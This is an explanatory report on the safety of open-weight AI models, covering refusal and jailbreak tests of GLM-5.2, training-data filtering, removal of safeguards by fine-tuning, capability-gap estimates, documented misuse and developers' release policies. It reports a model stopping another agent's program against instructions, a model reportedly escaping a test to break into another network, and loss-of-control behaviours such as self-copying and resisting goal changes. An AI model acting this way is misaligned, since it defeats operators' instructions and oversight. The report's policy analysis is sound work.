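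In one of Fangcun's long tasks, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. An explicit instruction reduced one kind of unwanted behaviour to 2% but failed to prevent another, so operators would need to test their own instructions.

### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models on hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

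GLM-5.2 refused most requests in one CAISI test but none of the tasks in another. In the first, CAISI gave it 30 requests about cyberattacks that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In the second, ten tasks each asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 steps.

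The difference probably comes from how the requests were worded. GLM-5.2 tended to refuse when a request sounded criminal and to comply when the same kind of work looked like a technical exercise. Security professionals do that work legitimately, so refusing it would hinder them. But criminals can leave out the reason for a request, so a safeguard that depends on stated intentions won't stop many of them.

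GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models.

Some of the contrast with American models comes from the test conditions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service. It tested the American models with their providers' filters on, as the public gets them. This fairly compares what users can get, but it doesn't show that the American models would refuse more if someone stole their weights and ran them without filters.

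A low refusal rate is also more serious in a more capable model. On the test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the providers' filters on the American models for this comparison because the scores would otherwise have partly reflected refusals.

CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. The tests above differ a good deal in which versions of a model they covered:

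| Model and tester | With the provider's guardrails | Weights as published, no guardrails | Trained to comply | Trained to be better at a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, tested by its developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inkling, tested by its developer | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by a paid outsider | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, tested by the US government | No | Yes | No | No |

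Only the developers altered the model in their tests. Lack of access doesn't always explain this, since CAISI had the weights on its own machines. OpenAI's kind of test requires a large budget and specialists in both AI and biology, and it produces a more dangerous model that the testers have to keep secure. A well-funded public body could run such a test after a release, but the weights would already be public. To influence the release decision, outsiders would need the weights, or at least access to hosted fine-tuning, some weeks before it is made.

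### Filtering the training data

If refusals don't last, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, so the developer can use software to remove documents about, say, dangerous viruses before that stage. Someone who then strips out the model's refusals can get less dangerous information from it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea on open-weight models. Thinking Machines cites it as evidence that filtering out whole documents lowers a model's scores on tests of harmful knowledge and leaves unrelated abilities intact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multi-stage filter used in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Five researchers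 worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent review of the first.

The larger drawback is that the filter also removed many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It would remove 950 dangerous documents and miss 50, and it would also remove 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of the removed documents would therefore be harmless. The developer would lose only about 2% of the collection, but the losses would probably be mostly ordinary biology and medicine, which a hospital might care about.

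OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. To test whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in the same way. They trained both models to comply with harmful requests. If the cuts had made a difference, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than its general ability would predict, but it didn't. The researchers wrote that filtering hadn't led to "easy wins".

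The two results may be compatible. Halving the amount of biology in a model's training data still leaves a great deal of it, which is very different from removing the subject. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on such details, and they complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation it used for filtering. Developers could publish both figures with almost no effort.

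Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes material on an entire scientific or engineering field. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings and procedures that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. The company still calls this an open question, since a capable enough model might reconstruct the filtered material.

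Hacking is much harder to filter out of training data because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend computers, and much of it is ordinary programming. The gpt-oss experiment also suggests that general ability matters more for hacking than specialist texts. The model's main failings were things like giving up early and managing its time badly. A later model without those failings would probably be a better hacker even if its developer had removed every document on hacking from the training data.

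Filtering also leaves the removed information available outside the model. Someone can connect the finished model to a search engine, or paste the missing documents into the prompt, and a model that is good at reading scientific papers can use them. Web search was one of the two main reasons OpenAI's altered model improved at biology. Filtering would still help against people who don't know what to look for, or where the dangerous material is hard to find.

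An attacker could also train the model further on the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues didn't try this, and they say their study may have underestimated the risk as a result. But they suggest that adding biology data back might not bring quick gains, because removing it had so little effect.

Developers who try filtering have to wait a long time to learn whether it worked. For example, a filter that misses dangerous documents in one language may look fine until the end of training, when the only complete remedy is to start again. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need stricter filters.

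### Training a model to resist later changes

A developer that hasn't filtered its training data can try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, but this has proved difficult. The developer can also train a model so that later attempts to teach it a harmful task work badly.

Both methods have limits. Casper and colleagues state that an attacker with enough data and enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most hope to increase the effort this takes. A claim that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" therefore means little without a figure for how much effort testers put into defeating it.

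Suppose one safeguard costs $500 in computing to defeat and another costs $50,000. Both might discourage a teenager with a gaming computer, and the $50,000 one would also stop many small criminal groups, but neither would stop the attacker in OpenAI's study, who had at least a million dollars. The first attacker to succeed could also end the protection against everyone else by publishing the altered weights for them to download.

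Resistance to training could also make a model less useful. People often choose open-weight models to fine-tune them, and a safeguard that hinders training on dangerous viruses might also make it harder for a hospital to train the model on infectious diseases. Developers should measure that loss and report it along with the safeguard's strength.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes made models behave harmfully. A hospital that fine-tuned a model only on patient letters could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the hospital should repeat the safety tests afterwards rather than rely on the original developer's results. Some of the research used hosted fine-tuning, so providers of this service also need to check altered models.

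OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach the company's "High" level of risk. They thought that continuing to publish weights safely would then probably require new ways to stop people from training models for certain tasks. They also called for more investment in defences outside the model, including protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, which would still work after someone had removed all of the model's own safeguards.

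## What has been observed after weights were published

Defences outside the model take time to build, and how much time defenders have depends partly on how soon an open-weight model catches up with the best closed models. Researchers now measure this lag regularly. They have also counted downloads and altered copies, and recorded some cases of misuse and benefit. The evidence is much better on how widely models spread than on their effects, because nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers.

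### How researchers measure the gap

Most estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Researchers test an open-weight model, then look up when a closed model first did equally well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

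The gap grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the model it was compared with had changed.

Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models are mostly longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result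 weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. Its overall estimate, published in July, was a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

The research group Epoch AI tested a newer model, GLM-5.3. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The table adds other estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from *The state of open source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

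| Estimate | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
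| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates of the lag in hacking ability are closer than they look because they measure it at different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is six to seven months if counted from October, but four to five months if counted from August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The shorter lag is within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

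The measured lag also depends on the rule for matching models. Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open one. Suppose an open model scores 51, and ten weeks ago the best closed score jumped from 50 to 70. Under this rule the open model is ten weeks behind, although its score is much closer to that of the older closed model.

This may have happened with Llama 3.1, which Raschka puts 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that averaged the results of four tests, found that open models caught up with GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release. The two analyses used different tests, so the matching rule probably explains only part of the disagreement.

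Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public tests and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers of both open and closed models can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the difference is only a hint that open models benefit more from it.

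These estimates exclude models that companies use only internally, so the gap between the best open model and the best existing model is probably larger than estimated.

The risk from open-weight models can also rise while the gap between them and closed models stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, found that the gap had broadly held since July. But closed models had improved sharply at hacking in the spring, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, now did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

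### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Only defenders with access to those models get the full benefit.

Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was close but not quite equal.

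Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw in a hospital's records software, the supplier takes two months to fix it, and the hospital takes three to install the update. The whole process takes six months, so if attackers get a similar model after four, the hospital is exposed for two months.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Installing fixes faster would therefore help even where defenders can't find flaws any sooner. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain,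 Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already urged organisations to prepare.

Defenders may have more time to prepare for attackers who have only ordinary computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. But attackers with money can rent hardware that runs larger models.

### Downloads, derived models and countries of origin

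In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mostly through Hugging Face. They assigned each model to the place where its developer is headquartered.

| Developer's headquarters | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

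Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. People also make new models from published ones, usually by fine-tuning them. The share of new derived models based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

About three-quarters of these downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the models in the safety debate. Larger models can still spread widely. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b.

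Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automatic test that fetches a model every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads it once and serves 10,000 employees adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates and are more precise than the public counts, but they don't show what happens after the download either.

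OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most used open models each month. In January 2026, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the text handled by those ten. By August, according to Mozilla, eight of the service's ten most used models overall had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. These figures don't include models that companies run on their own machines.

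### Versions with safeguards removed

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. About 89 new models appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 each month afterwards.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. That is nearly as many as 10a Labs found a year later with copies included, so the two studies must have defined or detected them differently. Both found rapid growth. In the earlier study, the number of new models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the total as breaking its content rules.

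*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of altered versions have been made from gpt-oss alone. OpenAI was right to test a version without refusals before publishing the model, because other people soon made their own.

An altered model isn't evidence of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were for fraud or hacking. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. Even a malicious program may have no users, and some of the others may have harmed people without anyone noticing.

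### Documented misuse

In the clearest case, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material. This evidence identifies the kind of model with some confidence, but not which model produced a particular image.

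The evidence on hacking is weaker. The table includes incidents described in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, and in Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

| Case | Kind of model | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic child abuse images | Altered open-weight models | Fairly strong for the kind of model, weak for individual images |
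| Malicious programs on GitHub | Altered open-weight models | Strong, because the programs refer to the models, but no victims identified |
| Espionage campaign reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025 | Hosted | Strong, because the provider could see the requests, though outsiders rely on its account |
| Attacks on government bodies in an Asian country, August 2026 | Not stated | Weak; Booz Allen says only that suspected Chinese attackers "reportedly" used autonomous AI |
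| Wave of serious software flaws and thefts, October 2026 | Not established | Very weak; it came after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but timing alone can't show a link |

Booz Allen also describes the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model escaped from a test in July and broke into another organisation's network. This was a failure to contain a model rather than a case of people misusing one.

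Misuse of hosted models is easier to document than misuse of open-weight models. As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals misuse hosted models 100 times and open-weight models 200 times. If providers detect half of the hosted cases, and investigators trace one in 20 of the open-weight cases to the model used, the public will hear about 50 hosted cases and 10 open-weight ones. A list of reported incidents therefore can't establish which kind of model criminals use more.

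In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In October Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, but that more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence of much change. Reports of critical flaws and hacks then increased sharply, in what some called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it".

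The lack of an obvious catastrophe is good evidence against the most extreme prediction, because people would have noticed if public infrastructure had collapsed. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because companies may take months to discover a break-in and many never identify the tools the attacker used. Lambert also campaigns for open models and admits he is not a cybersecurity expert.

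### Research that used open weights

Researchers often use open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers about language models. In papers that used several model families, open-weight models made up 59.3% of the uses. Among papers that used only one family, 22.0% used Qwen. This was about half of all the open-weight choices, so about 44% of these papers used an open-weight model.

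Not all of those papers needed the weights. A researcher who only sends questions to a model could use a hosted one, and may have chosen Qwen because it was cheap. Research on a model's internal workings usually needs the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best available. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on access to weights.

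These benefits are real, but the number of papers is a poor measure of them, because one paper could improve every hosted model even if a hundred others led to no better safeguards. None of these sources measures how much safer any model became.

### Defensive tools

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that some of the flaws were about 40 years old. If Z.ai's figures are right, the model can help defenders. But Z.ai already had the weights, so the result doesn't show that publishing them was necessary.

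The 10,000 flaws found with Mythos Preview support the same point, since Anthropic never published that model's weights. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the teams examined different software and may have counted flaws differently. Better evidence for publication would be a count of flaws fixed by organisations that couldn't access a hosted model or couldn't send it their code.

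### Cost savings and private data

AISI's figures on cost are the best available, because it compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, about 60% less than Claude Opus 4.6 at $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 98% less than Claude Opus 4.5 at $12.50.

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, so they don't include the cost of buying and running a server. Prices can also change, and Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. The savings are the same for attackers as for legitimate users such as hospitals.

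Mozilla supports open models, so its general conclusions warrant some caution, but its survey of developers includes results unfavourable to them. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often. The most common difficulty was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27% mentioned.

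An organisation that runs its own model can keep its data in-house, but some privacy problems remain because it has to secure the system itself. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of the developers named security, privacy or legal compliance as a difficulty.

For some users, a hosted model is not a practical alternative. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who identify disease in cassava leaves using a model on a phone with no signal. It also describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. These examples show that published weights help some people, but not how many, or how much their harvests or services improve.

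### Why nobody knows the net effect

Researchers can observe what happens after a model is published, but not what would have happened without the release. If attacks increase after a release, better closed models may be part of the cause. Between April and October 2026, the highest score for a closed model on Epoch AI's hacking index rose from 165 to 171, while GLM-5.3 became available with a score of 160.

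Models that companies host before publishing the weights might allow a useful comparison. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October and published its weights in November. Researchers could compare incidents before and after the weights were published, since the model's abilities stayed the same and only the form of access changed. The comparison would still be difficult, because the interval was short, attackers need time to adopt a new model, and victims may not discover an attack until much later. Companies could make it more informative by leaving a longer interval and sharing records of the misuse they detect before publication.

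## How developers have decided whether to publish weights

In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and looked for misuse between them. This is one of the best documented release decisions, though most of the record comes from OpenAI itself. Explanations of release decisions usually come from the developers who made them. These accounts are better evidence of what a developer did than of why, because a developer that keeps a model closed to earn money from it can truthfully mention safety as well.

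### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs, which earlier models did badly. OpenAI published only the smallest version, without the training data or training code. It feared people would use the largest version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

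OpenAI then published larger versions one at a time and gave some research groups access to those it was still withholding. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the newly published version | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
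| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. When it published the last version, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

GPT-2's release led to little visible misuse, which seemed to support critics who had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. But misuse would have been hard to notice, because people who receive spam rarely learn which program wrote it. People have since used stronger models for most of the purposes OpenAI listed, so the company may have identified a real threat that GPT-2 was too weak to pose.

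Withholding the largest version also gave less protection than planned. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's release of its largest version in November could therefore add little harm, and the Cornell ratings suggest that this version was only slightly more convincing than the smaller one OpenAI had published in August.

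OpenAI had staged the release by size so it could watch how people used a weaker model before it published a stronger one. But months without misuse of the smaller versions are little reassurance if the largest can do something they can't do at all.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta chose a different compromise for LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights and use them for non-commercial work. By 3 March someone had posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it kept approving applicants and said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

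Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software for running LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. The leak wasn't responsible for all of this, since university researchers could get the weights legitimately, but it meant that Meta no longer controlled who could use them.

Restricting weights to approved people fails if even one of them leaks the weights, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. With 1,000 recipients, it is over 99%. Careful vetting lowers the chance per person, but a developer that wants to serve a whole research community has to approve many people.

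Limiting access to a small group of testers is much safer, and a developer can reduce the risk further by letting them work on its own computers instead of sending them the weights. But LLaMA's weights were useful to researchers partly because they could download them, and access only in a secure room at Meta would have helped far fewer researchers.

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence. The leak of the first LLaMA model's weights may have made that decision easier, since restricting access to approved applicants had already failed to contain them, but Meta also had business reasons to want more users.

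### OpenAI's delay in 2025

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed it until later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July he postponed it again, without setting a new date, to allow time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence.

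The delay is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because its staff ran the worst-case tests of altered versions during this period and reported that the results contributed to the decision. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests led OpenAI to change the model, or whether it would have published the model on the same day without them.

Competition may also have played a part. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) dates two strong Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, to July 2025. OpenAI might have wanted time to avoid an unflattering comparison with them, although no public evidence shows this.

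Waiting also made gpt-oss look safer by the standard OpenAI used, because Kimi K2 became one of the models in the comparison. The altered gpt-oss only matched Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. If OpenAI had published in early July, before Kimi K2 was available, the same model would have added more to what people could already download. The delay reduced OpenAI's share of the responsibility without making the world safer.

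### Moves towards closed release

OpenAI had withheld the weights of its best models for most of the time between the two releases. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a hosted service. It said that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that a hosted service made it easier to stop misuse. All three reasons favoured a hosted service, so the decision doesn't show which mattered most.

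Meta's position has changed too. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, connects such moves to AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies. A country that relies on downloaded models would keep its existing copies if developers stopped publishing, but those copies would gradually fall behind.

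Mozilla reported that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. It also found that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' general index were closed and the next four had open weights. A company with the best model can charge for access, while one slightly behind may gain more from publishing. If so, a developer that catches up with the leaders has a commercial reason to close its next model at about the same time as the safety reasons for closing it become stronger.

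### Why developers publish

Public statements by a few executives reveal little about other developers' motives. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer communities, research institutes, startups and large technology companies. The developers' goals included giving more people access to AI, promoting open science, building up a regional industry, and covering languages that existing models handled badly.

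These motives can justify very different releases. A team that wants a model to work in a neglected language may need only a small one, so it can publish the weights with little risk of helping anyone build a weapon. If a team instead wants everyone to have the most capable AI, it has to consider whether publishing the weights is safe.

Safety isn't among the main motives in the study, probably because the researchers asked why people joined open projects, not why others stayed out. They interviewed nobody who had decided to keep a model closed, so their results can't show how developers who publish differ from those who don't. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

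For companies, the study draws on earlier public statements. Zuckerberg said of Llama that "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin", meaning that wide use would help Meta improve the model. In a leaked memo, Google developers similarly argued that the company had no lasting advantage over open source and should try to own the ecosystem around it.

Outside developers may improve open models more slowly than Zuckerberg hoped. Linåker and colleagues cite research in which 1% of the models on Hugging Face received 99% of the downloads. Users there tend to move quickly from one new model to the next, and they ask for documentation and support more often than they contribute improvements. A popular model like Llama might still attract enough help to make publishing its weights worthwhile, but developers of small projects who publish weights for this reason will probably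 be disappointed.

Some projects work in public from the beginning. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries contributed to BigScience's BLOOM, and the Marin project lets outsiders follow its research and propose changes. Most developers instead build a model privately and then release it, so they have an obvious point at which to stop and test it. A project like Marin would need to decide earlier what it is willing to make public, because a review at the end of training would be too late for anything people had already copied.

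### The stages Thinking Machines proposes

Thinking Machines wants to publish weights but considers it unsafe to do so indiscriminately. It plans to judge the safety of a release partly by the model and partly by how well prepared other people are for it. A model held back today might be safe to publish later, after hospitals and software companies have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

Defenders need access to a capable model to prepare, but every extension of access lets in more people who might misuse it. Thinking Machines would therefore start with the people most likely to use the model for defence. The first two columns of the table follow its plan. The company hasn't yet defined what evidence it should require before moving to the next stage, so the last column contains suggestions.

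| Stage | What it is for | Evidence that could justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Find and fix weaknesses, and anticipate misuse | Users have installed most of the important fixes |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the provider's computers | Build specialised tools that detect and block attacks | The tools work against attacks that use a similar model |
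| Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings | Find out how its safeguards fail and how dangerous an altered version could be | Altered versions stay below a limit set in advance |
| The public uses it under monitoring | Reveal patterns of misuse before control is lost | Serious misuse is rare even though the provider looks for it |

The first stage resembles how security researchers report a flaw privately so the supplier can fix it before criminals learn of it. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview. An example of the second stage is the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition whose winners fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI has also fine-tuned gpt-oss into filters that check whether text complies with an operator's rules. The third stage matters because researchers who studied open weights directly learned how easily people can remove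 a model's refusals.

At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it could stay there without ever publishing the weights. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because defences built with an old model may not work against attackers who have a newer one.

The company admits that it hasn't settled how to measure readiness, how much uncertainty should count against a release, or what should make it stop. A developer without a stopping rule can keep widening access as long as no disaster has happened. Because misuse often takes months to discover, the developer could reach the last stage before it has the evidence from the first. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions.

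Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would lose less by pausing at that stage than a company with no such product would. The plan also had little influence on the decision to release Inkling, which the company based mainly on the comparison with existing open-weight models.

### What DeepSeek assesses before a release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing serious risks. The summary includes most of the details that Thinking Machines left open, including named risk areas, conditions for each level of capability, and a body that must approve the release. ChinaTechNews describes the policy as the first Chinese one of its kind written specifically for open weights.

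DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights because this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models, keeps users' data on their own computers and gives defenders tools they can adapt. Its AI risk management policy covers which models it should release this way and on what conditions. Approval to host a model doesn't include approval to offer its weights for download. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the decisions are separate because the company has less control after publication.

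DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes behaviour such as a model copying itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals under loss of control (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*).

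In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. A model may be able to deceive people but rarely try, which is less worrying in a chatbot than in a model that criminals can train to deceive. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to repeat the tests without its service guardrails.

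The evaluators then record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to cumulative risk. The last entry could reveal harm that builds up over many releases.

### The three tiers and the ethics committee

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest available open-weight model and with leading closed models. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

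| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), tests without guardrails, consideration of staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
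| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

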